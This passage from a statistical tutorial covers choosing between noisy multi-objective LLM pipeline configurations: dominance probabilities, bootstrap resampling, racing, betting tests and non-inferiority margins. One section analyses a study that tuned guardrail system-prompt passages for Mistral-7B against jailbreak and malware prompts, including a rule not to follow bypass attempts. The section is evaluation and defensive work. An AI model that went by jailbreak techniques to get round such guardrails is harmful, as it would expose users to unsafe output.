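When the data favour neither candidate, each dominates the other with probability 0.25 on two objectives and 0.125 on three, so B's 0.35 is weak evidence. Each objective the team adds also makes a threshold such as 0.9 harder to reach.

### Early methods and the Rolling Tide algorithm

Ranking candidates by the probability of dominance goes back to two papers from 2001. Teich (2001), in *Pareto-Front Exploration with Uncertain Objectives*, modelled the noise as uniform between fixed bounds, so two candidates that are far enough apart can be ordered with certainty. Hughes (2001), in *Evolutionary Multi-objective Ranking with Uncertainty and Noise*, treated normal noise with a known variance. Fieldsend and Everson (2005), in *Multi-objective optimisation in the presence of uncertainty*, then used these probabilities to maintain an archive whose members are mutually non-dominating with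 a known probability. The archive deliberately includes some candidates that look dominated, so that it rarely excludes one that belongs on the true front.

The same two researchers later took a simpler approach. Fieldsend and Everson, in *The Rolling Tide Evolutionary Algorithm*, estimate no variances or probabilities and instead keep re-evaluating the front. Each iteration has four steps:

1. The algorithm creates a new candidate from members of the current front and evaluates it once.
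2. If no front member dominates the candidate, it joins the front. Otherwise it goes into a reserve.
3. The algorithm re-evaluates the front member with the fewest evaluations and updates its average.
4. It recomputes the front. If the re-evaluated member's average has worsened, candidates that it used to dominate can return from the reserve.

The last part of the run only re-evaluates candidates. Without the reserve, a good candidate that lost to a lucky one would stay discarded even after the lucky one's score fell.

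Fieldsend and Everson also measured how far an archive's scores were from the true values when an algorithm evaluated each candidate only once. In four standard algorithms, the average error started at the level expected from the noise and then rose above it as the archives filled with candidates that had received lucky scores.

### Bootstrap estimates

The formula above assumes a particular error distribution. The bootstrap avoids this by using the observed results as a stand-in for the whole population. For two pipelines scored on the same prompts, a team can proceed as follows:

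1. Draw n prompts at random, with replacement, from the n prompts in the test set.
2. Calculate both pipelines' scores on this artificial sample.
3. Record whether one dominates the other.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the share of samples in which it did.

Using the same draw for both pipelines keeps their results paired. If each objective has its own prompt set, the team draws from each set separately.

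The bootstrap can't reveal failures that the sample doesn't contain. If a pipeline answered none of 50 harmful requests, every artificial sample also has a harmful compliance rate of zero, so the method treats the rate as exactly zero. But a pipeline with a true rate of 5.8% would still have a 5% chance of answering none of the 50 requests.

### Evaluating only the doubtful candidates again

Aishwaryaprajna and Rowe cite a general result that if a search needs T evaluations without noise, it needs about σ²T log T when evaluations are repeated to average away normal noise of variance σ². Budszuhn, Krallmann and Horn (2025), in *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems*, try to repeat evaluations only where doing so could change the front. They add a resampling rule to NSGA-II, a widely used evolutionary algorithm that ranks a population by dominance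 and discards the worse half in each generation.

The bootstrap generates artificial averages for each candidate by adding random errors to its average score, to show how different that average might have been. Most candidates have only one or two evaluations, too few to show how much their scores vary, so the algorithm also uses errors from other candidates. For a candidate with N evaluations, each artificial average uses N − 1 errors from the candidate's own results and one from a pool of the 100 most recent errors in the search. A candidate with a single evaluation uses only the pool.

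From 100 such averages, the algorithm estimates the probability that the candidate dominates each member of the current front, and takes the highest of these probabilities. It evaluates the candidate again only if this probability lies between a lower and an upper threshold. Below the lower threshold, the candidate has little chance of reaching the front, and above the upper one, it is likely enough to dominate a member that no further evaluation is needed. Budszuhn and colleagues tried lower thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 and upper thresholds from 0.75 to 1.

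The pool requires all candidates to have similar noise. That is a poor assumption for rates, because the sampling variance at a true rate of 2% is about a twelfth of the variance at 40%.

The simulations compared the rule with the Rolling Tide algorithm, with other adaptive rules, and with NSGA-II using a fixed number of evaluations per candidate. Each method used 5,000 evaluations to choose its settings and then ran for 50,000. The table counts the runs in which each method came closest to the true front.

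| Method | Skewed noise (χ²) | Normal noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap rule | 1,194 | 549 | 107 |
| Fixed number of evaluations | 1,614 | 280 | 104 |
| Rolling Tide | 617 | 609 | 72 |
| Other adaptive rules | 175 | 542 | 17 |

The bootstrap rule was never far behind the best method, but it was not clearly better than the simplest alternative, the fixed scheme. It did significantly better than the fixed scheme in 20.7% of the simulated settings and significantly worse in 22.4%. Against Rolling Tide, it was better in 64.7% and worse in 24.7%. These percentages depend heavily on the mix of settings, and about three fifths of the runs had skewed noise.

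Under that skewed noise, the best policy was to evaluate each candidate once. Budszuhn and colleagues explain that an error can make a candidate look much worse than it is but only slightly better, so few bad candidates reach the front by luck. Normally distributed noise can also make a candidate look much better, and even a small amount of it made repeated evaluation worthwhile. When a harmful compliance rate is near zero, favourable errors are also limited, since a pipeline with a true rate of 2% can look at most 2 points better than it is. Errors in task quality are closer to normal. By this reasoning, repeated scoring would help a search more with quality than with rare harmful answers, although a 2-point error in harmful compliance may still matter a great deal at deployment.

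### Racing

Racing also saves evaluations, by dropping candidates as soon as their fate is clear. Marceau-Caron and Schoenauer (2014), in *Racing Multi-Objective Selection Probabilities*, apply it to an algorithm that must select μ candidates out of λ. In each round, the algorithm evaluates every candidate still in the race and applies its usual selection rule to the new scores. After t rounds, each candidate has an observed selection frequency. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution on a bounded range, says that with confidence 1 − δ the true selection probability lies within

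√(ln(2/δ) / (2t))

of that frequency. A candidate leaves the race as selected when its lower bound exceeds the upper bounds of at least λ − μ others. It leaves as rejected when its upper bound is below the lower bounds of at least μ others. The race ends when one group is full or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

Such general bounds need many rounds to separate candidates. Even if one candidate is selected in every round and another never is, their bounds separate only once t exceeds 2 ln(2/δ), which takes eight rounds at 95% confidence and two at 25%. A race with a maximum of five rounds and 95% confidence can therefore never drop a candidate early. Marceau-Caron and Schoenauer found the method very sensitive to the confidence level.

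They tested racing on five standard problems with three kinds of noise each. It was significantly better than a fixed number of evaluations in five of the 15 cases, slightly worse in two and statistically equivalent in the rest. However, they chose the best settings for each method after seeing the results. Budszuhn and colleagues choose settings on separate runs to avoid the selection bias this introduces.

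### When re-evaluation makes a search worse

Dinot, Doerr and colleagues (2023) proved in *Runtime Analyses of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms in the Presence of Noise* that, in one setting, checking a score again can stop a search from finishing in any reasonable time.

In this problem, the candidates are strings of n bits, and the objectives are the number of ones and the number of zeros. Every string is Pareto-optimal, because gaining a one means losing a zero. The algorithm has to collect n + 1 strings, one for each possible number of ones. At each step it flips one bit of an archived string and adds the new string to the archive. If two strings appear to have the same score, it keeps only one. With probability p, an evaluation returns the score of a string that differs from the evaluated string in one random bit.

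| Noise rate p | Each string evaluated once | Whole archive re-evaluated at every step |
|---|---|---|
| At most a small constant times 1/n² | Order n² log n steps | Order n² log n steps |
| Growing faster than log(n)/n², but at most a small constant times 1/n | Order n² log n steps | More steps than any polynomial in n |

Without noise, the time is also of order n² log n. Re-evaluation hurts because each extra evaluation is another chance for noise to make the algorithm delete a string. With n = 100 and p = 1/2000, the algorithm with re-evaluation makes about 100 evaluations per step near the end of the search and misreads a string roughly once every 20 steps. Each misreading can make two different strings look equal, and the algorithm then deletes one of them. If it evaluates only the new string, it misreads one once every 2,000 steps and has time to recover.

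This result does not count against averaging, because the proof replaces the old score with a fresh one at each step, whereas the Rolling Tide algorithm and the bootstrap rule average all the scores they have. The problem also has no bad candidates for re-evaluation to expose, and its noise changes the string before evaluation. Dinot and colleagues speculate that re-evaluation is the better strategy when noise is added to the score itself, since a stored score could otherwise be better than any real candidate's and never leave the archive. Errors in pipeline scores are closer to that case.

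The rule for deleting candidates also matters. In *Analysing the Robustness of NSGA-II under Noise*, Dang, Opris and colleagues (2023) added large errors to all objectives with a fixed probability per evaluation. A close relative of Dinot's algorithm failed badly because it kept discarding large parts of its archive. On one benchmark problem, NSGA-II still found the whole front efficiently when the probability of these errors was below one half.

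*Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) extends the case for single evaluations to problems with one objective. It attributes this robustness to random changes usually shifting a candidate's score more than noise does, so the search can correct a wrong score by finding a good enough candidate more easily than noise can produce new wrong scores. This often doesn't hold when a team edits one sentence of a system prompt, because the edit may change the score less than the noise does.

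### A search over 48 guardrail configurations

*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) provides real data on a small safety pipeline. The pipeline adds guardrails to Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model, through four optional passages in the system prompt. JB1 is an instruction not to follow attempts to bypass the model's rules, and JB2 is a warning against role-play that simulates an unsafe system. MW1 prohibits malware in general terms, while MW2 gives concrete patterns for refusing harmful coding requests. There are 16 combinations of these passages and three filter settings (none, "mild" and "strict"), which makes 48 configurations.

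Each configuration responded to 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreak prompts (attempts to get the model to break its rules) and 50 benign requests. A classifier then processed each request with its response and flagged harmful exchanges. Lower scores are better on all three measures.

The front below comes from the scores of 47 configurations, leaving out JB2 and MW1 with the strict filter. Its four members all use the mild filter.

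| Passages in the system prompt | Malware flagged | Jailbreaks flagged | Benign flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| JB1, JB2 | 38% (19 of 50) | 90% (45) | 30% (15) |
| JB2, MW2 | 40% (20) | 90% (45) | 20% (10) |
| JB1, JB2, MW2 | 42% (21) | 90% (45) | 16% (8) |
| JB1, JB2, MW1 | 44% (22) | 88% (44) | 22% (11) |

The last configuration is on the front only because of a single jailbreak prompt. If 45 had been flagged instead of 44, JB2 with MW2 would dominate it. Treating average response time as a fourth objective would add two more configurations to the front.

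The first and third rows differ only in MW2. Adding it appears to lose 4 points on malware and gain 14 on benign requests. Assuming independent errors and flat priors, the version with MW2 is better on malware with probability 0.34 and on benign requests with probability 0.95. It is therefore better on both with probability 0.33, so the apparent trade-off may not exist. The version without MW2 is better on both with probability 0.03. Both versions had 45 jailbreaks flagged. If the team also treats the true jailbreak rates as unknown, each version is equally likely to be better on jailbreaks, so the probabilities of being better on all three objectives are half of 0.33 and 0.03.

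With only fifty prompts, even large differences are uncertain. Without guardrails, the classifier flagged 48% of the malware exchanges, 98% of the jailbreaks and 42% of the benign ones. The configuration combining JB1, JB2 and MW2 with the mild filter did better on every measure, but under the same assumptions the probability that it dominates the unguarded model is only 0.69. If the true difference on malware were the observed 4 points, a team would need about 490 malware requests per configuration to establish its direction with probability 0.9.

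Abdulkadir also tried a faster search with Optuna, a standard optimisation library. It ran 24 trials with 10 prompts per dataset and minimised a weighted sum of the three flagged rates and the response time. He then scored the best five configurations on all 50 prompts per dataset. The trials took 720 responses and the final scoring took 750, for a total of about a fifth of the 7,200 in the full grid.

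A 40% rate has a standard error of 15 points with 10 prompts and 7 points with 50. Abdulkadir reports that the best result from the search matched or slightly improved on the best result from the grid. But the grid already contained every configuration in the search space, so any improvement reflects variation between runs.

### What the classifier measured

The probabilities above assume the study's measures are accurate, but these have serious faults. The same classifier blocks responses and grades the pipeline, so any harmful answer it fails to block is also missed in the grading. Abdulkadir acknowledges this and recommends a separate grader or human evaluation.

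The overlap may also mean that the malware score does not measure harmful compliance. The mild filter replaces a response with a canned refusal when the classifier gives the exchange a harm score of at least 0.5. Abdulkadir does not state the cut-off for grading, but if it is also 0.5, the filter has already replaced every response that the grader would flag. All 19 malware exchanges flagged for JB1 and JB2 would then contain canned refusals, and the grader would have flagged them because the requests were harmful.

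The benign score, which the study uses as a proxy for false refusals, does not measure them either. It counts harmless requests whose exchange the classifier flags as harmful, so a polite refusal of a harmless request would usually count as a success. Without guardrails, the classifier flagged 42% of the benign exchanges, and the mild filter reduced this to 22%. With a cut-off of 0.5, the filter would have achieved this by refusing roughly 42% of the harmless requests. A team that minimised the benign score could therefore choose a pipeline that refuses more harmless requests.

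The filter names are also misleading. The "strict" filter intervenes only at a harm score of 0.8 or more, so it blocks less than the mild one. This is consistent with the jailbreak results, in which the classifier flagged 96% to 100% of exchanges with no filter, 90% to 94% with the strict filter and 88% to 90% with the mild one.

### Shared prompts and the noise model

The probability of 0.33 also assumes independent errors, but the study's scores are too close together for that assumption to hold. Even if the 16 configurations with the mild filter had identical true malware rates, independent errors would give their scores a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the actual figure is 3.0. All the configurations answered the same prompts, so much of the error cancels when they are compared. The benign scores have a standard deviation of 3.2 points, compared with the 5.9 expected from independent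 errors.

If a team uses these smaller figures as the errors of the individual scores, the probability that adding MW2 improves both measures falls from 0.33 to 0.17, which makes the trade-off look more real. A proper paired estimate requires the result for each prompt.

The flat prior causes a different error because it leaves observed differences at full size, even when they are partly luck. Among the 16 configurations with the mild filter, JB1 with JB2 has the highest benign score, and adding MW2 gives the lowest. The 14-point difference between them is the largest of 120 pairwise differences, so luck probably contributed to it. A prior that favors small differences would bring the probability on each measure closer to one half.

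Rerunning both configurations on the same 50 malware requests would not remove the data noise (the error from the choice of prompts) and could hide it. If the two configurations scored 19 and 21 on every rerun, a bootstrap over the reruns would show no variation and give a probability of 1 that the version without MW2 is better on malware. Under the independence assumption, the probability would still be 0.66.

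A team therefore needs new prompts to resolve a doubtful comparison, and it should run both configurations on them so that the results remain paired. It must also decide how high the probability of dominance has to be before acting on it, because an estimate of 0.8 does not by itself limit how often the team will replace a good incumbent with a worse candidate.

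## Testing each change before it is accepted

The simplest way to choose between a candidate and the incumbent is to keep whichever has the higher measured score. This rule, called greedy acceptance, accepts any measured gain above zero. A team that wants to accept fewer false improvements has to require a larger gain. How much larger depends on the measurement error and on how often proposed changes really help.

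### A model of proposals and errors

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model a round in which a language model proposes K candidates and the team scores each of them on the same n items as the incumbent. Their model has four parts:

- The proposal mean μ is the average true effect of a proposed change on accuracy. It is negative when most changes do harm.
- The proposal spread s is the standard deviation of the true effects.
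- The measurement error e is the standard error of the measured difference between a candidate and the incumbent.
- The shared incumbent error is the part of e that is common to all candidates in the round. If the incumbent happens to do well on these items, every candidate looks worse than it is by the same amount.

Effects and errors are normal and independent of one another, and the items are fresh in each round.

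A team can estimate e from item-level results, using the variance formula for paired differences given earlier. With 10% discordant items and n = 40, e is about 5 percentage points. Comparing the candidates with each other instead of with the incumbent gives e_η, the part of the error specific to each candidate. In Hu and Tang's experiments, in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, e_η² was 44% to 60% of e², so the candidates shared about half of the error variance.

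The expected overstatement of the best-measured candidate's gain is then

κ_K × e_η² / √(s² + e_η²),

where κ_K is the expected maximum of K independent standard normal variables, about 1.03 for K = 4 and 1.77 for K = 16. The shared error drops out because it averages zero on fresh items. With s = 3 points, e = 5 points and no shared error, the best of four candidates looks 4.4 points better than it is, and the best of 16 looks 7.6 points better. If half of the error variance is shared, the figure for four candidates falls to 2.8.

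The formula applies to the best candidate whether or not the team accepts it. The bias is larger among accepted candidates when most proposals are harmful, because a harmful candidate needs a large lucky error to pass. A single candidate that is truly 5 points worse, measured with a standard error of 5 points, beats the incumbent 16% of the time. When it does, its average error is 7.6 points, so the team measures an average gain of 2.6 points from a change that actually loses 5.

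Greedy acceptance can therefore make a pipeline steadily worse while its log shows only gains. Suppose every proposal is truly 3 points worse than the incumbent, and e is again 5 points with no shared error. With four candidates per round, at least one scores higher than the incumbent 72% of the time, so the pipeline loses about 2.2 points per round on average. With 16 candidates, the chance of accepting one rises to 99%.

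### The Bayes threshold

If a team knows μ, s and e, it can estimate a candidate's true effect from its measured gain. With independent errors,

expected true effect = μ + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (measured gain − μ).

This is positive when the measured gain exceeds

−μe²/s².

With μ = −3, s = 3 and e = 5 points, the threshold is 8.3 points. A candidate with a measured gain of 5 points has an expected true effect of −0.9 points, so the team should keep the incumbent. The threshold is high because proposals usually do harm and because the error is larger than the real differences between candidates.

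The Bayes threshold is proportional to e², so it falls in proportion to 1/n as items are added. The threshold for a significance test at the 5% level is about 1.645e, so it falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n. The table uses the same μ and s and assumes that 10% of items are discordant.

| Items | Error e | Bayes threshold | 5% test threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 points | 33.3 points | 16.4 points |
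| 40 | 5 points | 8.3 points | 8.2 points |
| 160 | 2.5 points | 2.1 points | 4.1 points |
| 640 | 1.25 points | 0.5 points | 2.1 points |

The Bayes rule maximises the expected improvement from one decision but does not limit how often the team accepts a harmful change. A candidate exactly at its threshold is as likely to be worse than the incumbent as better. The test limits false acceptances but does not account for how good the proposals usually are.

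Under the model, greedy acceptance is the best rule only when μ is zero. When μ is positive, the formula gives a negative threshold and would accept a change with a small measured loss. Hu and Tang's working version also requires a positive measured gain, a safeguard they added after an early version estimated s as zero and began accepting candidates that measured worse than the incumbent.

The values of μ and s vary a great deal. For a small Qwen model classifying questions into 50 types, Hu and Tang's pilot runs gave μ = 5.6 and s = 8.6 for the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, and μ = −9.4 and s = 7.1 for later ones. At e = 5, the threshold is −1.9 points for the first rewrite and 4.7 points for later ones. On a task of sorting bank customers' messages, later rewrites by a larger model had μ = −0.2 and s = 0.6. The threshold there is 13.9 points, even though the mean effect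 is close to zero, because s is so small that almost any visible difference between candidates is noise.

To estimate μ and s, a team has to score a pilot batch of candidates on a large separate set. Hu and Tang used 600 items. Their estimates all concern accuracy. A safety team would need a separate pilot for each objective, because an edit written to stop harmful answers may well, on average, reduce harmful compliance but increase false refusals.

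With a shared error, no single threshold on the measured gain is enough, because the other candidates' scores are also informative. If all four candidates beat the incumbent by a wide margin, the likelier explanation is that the incumbent did badly on these items. Write m for the candidates' average measured gain and e_c² for the shared part of e². The expected true effect becomes

μ + [s² / (s² + e_η²)] × (measured gain − m) + [s² / (s² + e_η² + K·e_c²)] × (m − μ).

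The same measured gain can lead to acceptance or rejection, depending on the average gain across all candidates. Suppose half of the error variance is shared across four candidates, and the best has a measured gain of 8 points. If the four average a gain of 6 points, the best candidate's expected true effect is −1.0 points, so it is rejected. If they average a loss of 4 points, its expected true effect is +1.9 points, so it is accepted.

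### McNemar tests and select-then-confirm

A McNemar test needs no pilot. It uses only the discordant items, which one pipeline passes and the other fails. If the two pipelines are equally good, each of these is as likely to be a win for the candidate as a loss. The one-sided p-value is the probability of getting at least the observed number of wins from fair coin tosses, with one toss per discordant item. Five wins and no losses give p = 1/32, or about 0.031, which passes at the 5% level.

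In the earlier example, candidate A got four more of the 200 tasks right than the incumbent. With 8 wins and 4 losses, p is 0.19, and with 22 wins and 18 losses it is 0.32. Even with 4 wins and no losses, p is 0.063, so a net gain of four tasks cannot pass the test, however the wins and losses are split.

Select-then-confirm divides the items into two halves. The team picks the best of K candidates on one half and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other. The second score is not biased by the selection, provided the team has not used those items before. However, halving the items raises the error from 5 points to 7.1, and a candidate with no true advantage still passes this check about half the time.

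The following figures assume independent normal errors with e = 5 points on the full set.

| Rule | Accepts one of four candidates that are all 3 points worse | Accepts a single candidate that is 6 points better |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 72% | 88% |
| Select-then-confirm | 27% | 64% |
| 5% test on the best candidate | 5% | 33% |

Stricter rules accept fewer harmful changes but also reject more real improvements. Experiments have to settle which rule gives the best pipeline after many rounds, and in them the stricter rules have not been as clearly better as this table might suggest.

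### PACE's betting test

A McNemar test fixes the number of items in advance. If a team checks the p-value after every few items and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05, it will accept useless changes more than 5% of the time. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE* (Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation), proposes a test that allows such checking. It works like a series of bets:

1. The evidence for the candidate starts at 1.
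2. The team runs the candidate and the incumbent on the next item. If they get the same result, the evidence stays where it is.
3. If only the candidate succeeds, the evidence is multiplied by 1.5. If only the incumbent succeeds, it is multiplied by 0.5.
4. The team accepts the candidate as soon as the evidence reaches 20. If the items run out before that, it keeps the incumbent.

In general, the factors are 1 + λ and 1 − λ, where λ is the share of the evidence staked on each discordant item. The acceptance level is 1/α, where α is the permitted rate of false acceptance. PACE uses λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05.

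Eight straight wins are enough to accept a change, because 1.5⁸ is 25.6, while seven give only 17.1. One early loss raises the requirement to ten wins, because the loss halves the total and half of 1.5⁹ is only 19.2. On average, it takes 1.7 wins to make up for a loss. The McNemar test needed only five straight wins; PACE needs more because it allows stopping at any point. On a 16-item set, PACE can rarely accept a change.

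If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, a win is at most as likely as a loss, so the factors 1.5 and 0.5 average 1 or less. The evidence starts at 1 and is therefore never expected to increase from one item to the next. Because it is also never negative, Ville's inequality limits its probability of ever reaching 20 to 1/20, however many items the team runs and whenever it decides to stop.

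With the fixed bet, the evidence shrinks in the long run when wins make up less than 63% of the discordant items, because the losses reduce it more than the wins increase it, so collecting more data doesn't help. A candidate that wins 60% of discordant items is truly better, yet the probability that its evidence ever reaches 20 is at most 49%. With λ = 0.2 its evidence would grow, but would typically need about 150 discordant items to reach 20, or 750 items in all if a fifth are discordant. Under the original bet, Candidate A's evidence would end at 0.03 with 22 wins and 18 losses. With 8 wins and 4 losses it would end at 1.6, unless all eight wins came first and took it past 20 before any loss.

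### When the 5% limit fails

The limit applies to one candidate that is chosen before the test and tested on items nobody used to write or choose it. ZayxShawn states that the limit covers each decision separately, not the whole run. A team that tests 100 useless candidates this way should expect up to five false acceptances.

Picking the best of K candidates and then testing it on the same items breaks the condition, because the team chose that candidate for its many wins on those items. With four useless candidates whose results are independent, the team could falsely accept one up to 19% of the time, and with 16, up to 56%. A McNemar test has the same problem. Dividing α by K fixes it. For PACE with four candidates, the evidence then has to reach 80, which takes eleven straight wins.

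Reusing items from round to round is harder to correct. As with GEPA's minibatches, a language model may write rules that fit only the failures it has just seen. If it writes one rule for each of eight items that the incumbent failed, the new prompt wins all eight and can pass PACE, even if it is no better on any other request. Reuse can also cause a better prompt to be rejected. If the incumbent won an earlier round partly by luck on these items, later candidates have to beat its inflated score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in and suggest that it works like a hidden threshold.

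PACE's experiments reused the same development set of 40 problems in every round. ZayxShawn argues that testing each decision at level α curbs the effect of reuse in practice, but presents this as an empirical claim, not a proven one. Hu and Tang, however, conclude that reuse voids the guarantee, and they judge the rules by how their decisions perform on held-out data rather than by the nominal error rates.

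### Extending the test to two objectives

PACE tests whether a candidate is better on one measure, but a safety team also needs to know that the candidate is not much worse on another. The extension below is derived from a more general betting test, and none of the papers discussed here includes a test of it on a safety pipeline.

The general test applies to the mean of any quantity with known limits. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2026) states it for observations between 0 and 1. To test whether the true mean is above m, the team multiplies the evidence by 1 + λ(observation − m) after each observation, with λ between 0 and 1/m so that the evidence can't become negative. The team may change λ between items as long as it sets each value before seeing that item's result. An earlier paper, *Estimating means of bounded random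 variables by betting* (2020), proves that every test martingale (a non-negative evidence process that stays fair when the stated mean is correct) has this form.

For false refusals, run both pipelines on the same legitimate requests and define X for each one:

- X = 1 if the incumbent refuses and the candidate answers.
- X = 0 if they do the same.
- X = −1 if the incumbent answers and the candidate refuses.

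The mean of X is the reduction in the false refusal rate. Let δ be the non-inferiority margin, for instance 0.02 for an increase of 2 percentage points. The claim to be rejected is that the candidate raises the rate by δ or more, so that the mean of X is at most −δ. Rescaling X to lie between 0 and 1 turns the general test into the rule

new evidence = old evidence × [1 + λ(X + δ)], with λ between 0 and 1/(1 − δ).

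If the claim is true, the expected factor is at most 1, so Ville's inequality applies as before and the test passes when the product of the factors reaches 20. Unlike in PACE, requests on which the two pipelines agree count in the candidate's favour, because they are evidence against a large increase in refusals. The table shows the factors for δ = 0.02.

| λ | Same result | Refusal removed | New refusal | Identical results needed to reach 20 |
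|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.005 | 1.255 | 0.755 | 601 |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 1.51 | 0.51 | 302 |
| 1.02 (the maximum) | 1.0204 | 2.04 | 0 | 149 |

Even a candidate that behaves exactly like the incumbent needs about 149 requests to pass. At the bet size that gives this figure, a single new refusal permanently reduces the evidence to zero, so a team would normally bet less. With a smaller bet of λ = 0.5, one new refusal cancels the evidence from about 68 identical results.

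Most real changes remove some refusals and add others. If the candidate adds refusals on 2% of requests and removes them on another 2%, its true refusal rate is unchanged, and with λ = 0.4 the evidence typically takes about 660 requests to reach 20. A conventional test with a fixed sample of about 270 requests would pass the same candidate half the time. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas remove much of this difference for teams that can fix the number of items in advance. Their bets depend on the current evidence and on how many items remain, and for large samples their confidence intervals are as narrow as those from the usual normal approximation.

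The full rule accepts a candidate when it passes both PACE's test on task quality and the new test on false refusals. The two tests may finish at different times, and a test that has reached 20 still counts as passed afterward. Checking for harmful compliance would require a third test, like the one for false refusals but run on harmful requests.

### Requiring every test to pass, or only one

When a candidate must pass every test, the team can run each test at the full 5% level and still have at most a 5% chance of accepting a given bad candidate. If a candidate raises false refusals by more than the margin, the refusal test passes it at most 5% of the time, and requiring it to pass the quality test too can only lower its chance of acceptance. The quality test sets the same limit for a candidate that does not improve quality.

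Requiring a candidate to pass several tests makes a team miss more real improvements. If a good candidate has an 80% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it has a 64% chance of passing two and a 51% chance of passing three. To keep the overall chance at least 80%, the team can split the allowed 20% chance of a miss evenly among the tests, so that a good candidate has a 90% chance of passing each of two tests or a 93% chance of passing each of three. If sample sizes are fixed in advance, each test then needs about 39% more items with two tests and 60% more with three.

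A rule that accepts a candidate if it passes any one of several tests will accept useless candidates too often. With three independent tests at the 5% level, a useless candidate has a 14% chance of acceptance. To keep that chance to at most 5%, the team has to divide the 5% among the tests. This lowers a good candidate's chance of acceptance only slightly, because it needs to pass only one test.

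Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, combine the two cases in a rule for product experiments at the music-streaming company Spotify. They divide measures into success metrics, which a change should improve, and guardrail metrics, which it must not worsen by more than a margin. Spotify releases a change if at least one success metric is significantly better and all the guardrails are significantly non-inferior. With S success metrics and G guardrails, they prove that the following settings keep the false-acceptance rate at α and the rate of missed improvements at β:

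- test each guardrail at level α;
- test each success metric at level α/S;
- collect enough data for each test to have a miss rate of β/(G + 1).

A pipeline with task quality as its success metric, and false refusals and harmful compliance as its guardrails, would run each of the three tests at the 5% significance level.

Experimenters usually correct for false acceptances but forget to correct for false rejections. In simulations with five independent guardrails, each with an 80% chance of passing, Schultzberg and colleagues found that all five passed only 33% of the time. With their correction, all five passed 87% of the time. The simulated data came from a normal distribution, so the results illustrate the arithmetic but are weak evidence of how refusals behave. If the measures are strongly correlated, the uncorrected pass rate drops less, and the correction requires more data than necessary.

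### Candidates A and B

Suppose the team makes task quality the success metric and false refusals the guardrail, with a margin of 2 percentage points. Candidate A was 2 points better on quality and refused 1 point more often. As shown above, its gain of four tasks can't pass a McNemar test at 5%. It also fails the test on refusals. Even if its two extra refusals were the only discordant results among the 200 requests, the difference would have a standard error of 0.70 points. A's result is 1 point inside the margin, which is 1.4 standard errors, and a 5% test requires 1.645. A fails the betting test too, since even the best λ chosen with hindsight would bring the evidence to only 1.9.

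Candidate B was 1 point worse on quality, so it fails the success test. It could pass that test if the team made false refusals the success metric and quality the guardrail, because it refused six fewer requests than the incumbent. If B removed six refusals and added none, the McNemar p-value is 0.016 and B passes. With seven removed and one added, p is 0.035 and B still passes, but with eight removed and two added, p is 0.055 and it fails. PACE's evidence would reach only 11.4 in the first case. B would still have to show that its quality is no more than 2 points lower, and it fails that test for the same reason that A failed on refusals.

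The incumbent stays under either assignment of roles, but it may not be the best of the three, because 200 items are too few for any candidate with differences of this size to pass both tests. If A's true effects equal its measured ones, and its results differ from the incumbent's on 6% of tasks and 3% of legitimate requests, it would need about 1,300 tasks and 2,600 legitimate requests to have an 80% chance of passing both fixed-sample tests.

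A team that doesn't want to decide in advance which objective should improve could accept any candidate that is superior on at least one objective and non-inferior on the others. This is the closest statistical counterpart of dominance, and clinical trials use it for drugs with several outcomes. With two objectives, the simple version tests superiority on each at 2.5% and non-inferiority on each at 5%. At 2.5%, B would pass the superiority test on refusals only if it had added no refusals.

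*A Unified Approach to Simultaneous Testing of Superiority and Non-inferiority* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) replaces these separate levels with a single one for all the tests. For two uncorrelated outcomes and large samples, the level is 4.6% when the margin equals one standard error of the difference, and it falls to 2.5% when the margin is zero or very wide. In the paper's simulations, this method has more power than earlier ones. But the margin now affects whether a candidate counts as superior, and the paper reports an objection by Röhmel and colleagues that this is unacceptable. The objection matters in practice for a safety team, because changing the refusal margin could alter the verdict on task quality without any new data on quality.

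### Choosing the margin

A wider margin makes every non-inferiority test easier to pass. If the team had allowed 3 points instead of 2, A's refusal result in the best case above would have been 2.8 standard errors inside the margin, and A would have passed that test easily. The team has to set the margin before seeing the scores, because a margin chosen afterward can justify almost any candidate.

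To set the margin for how much worsening to accept, a team should first consider what that worsening would mean in use. For a pipeline that receives a million legitimate requests a day, a 2-percentage-point margin allows up to 20,000 more refusals a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on what users lose and what the team hopes to gain. The margin for harmful compliance usually has to be much smaller. If the current pipeline answers 2% of harmful requests, a 2-point margin would let that rate double.

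Testing against a small margin δ takes many prompts. Even when the candidate is identical to the incumbent, the test needs at least roughly 3/δ harmful requests, which is about 600 for a margin of 0.5 points and 3,000 for a margin of 0.1 points. Schultzberg and colleagues report that experimenters are reluctant to make a metric a guardrail when it would require too large a sample. If those experimenters still look at the metric when they decide, they run the same risk without knowing its size. A team that can't run enough prompts to test a strict limit on harmful compliance should report how large an increase its test can exclude.

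A safety margin also has to account for grader errors. The grader in the earlier example shrank a 3-point difference to 2.55 points, so it would shrink a 2-point increase to 1.7. A team that uses this grader and wants to rule out a true 2-point increase should therefore set its margin at 1.7 measured points, provided the grader makes the same errors on both pipelines.

A change can pass a non-inferiority test and still be significantly worse than the incumbent. Suppose a candidate refuses 1 percentage point more often than the incumbent in a test of 5,000 requests, and their outcomes differ on 4% of those requests. The 95% interval for the increase is about 0.4 to 1.6 points, entirely below the 2-point margin but also entirely above zero. Schultzberg and colleagues recommend a second test on each guardrail for this reason. Spotify's full rule also blocks a release if any metric is significantly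 worse, which gives some protection against margins that are too wide. A team that deliberately accepts a small loss for better quality would have to omit this test or treat its result as a warning.

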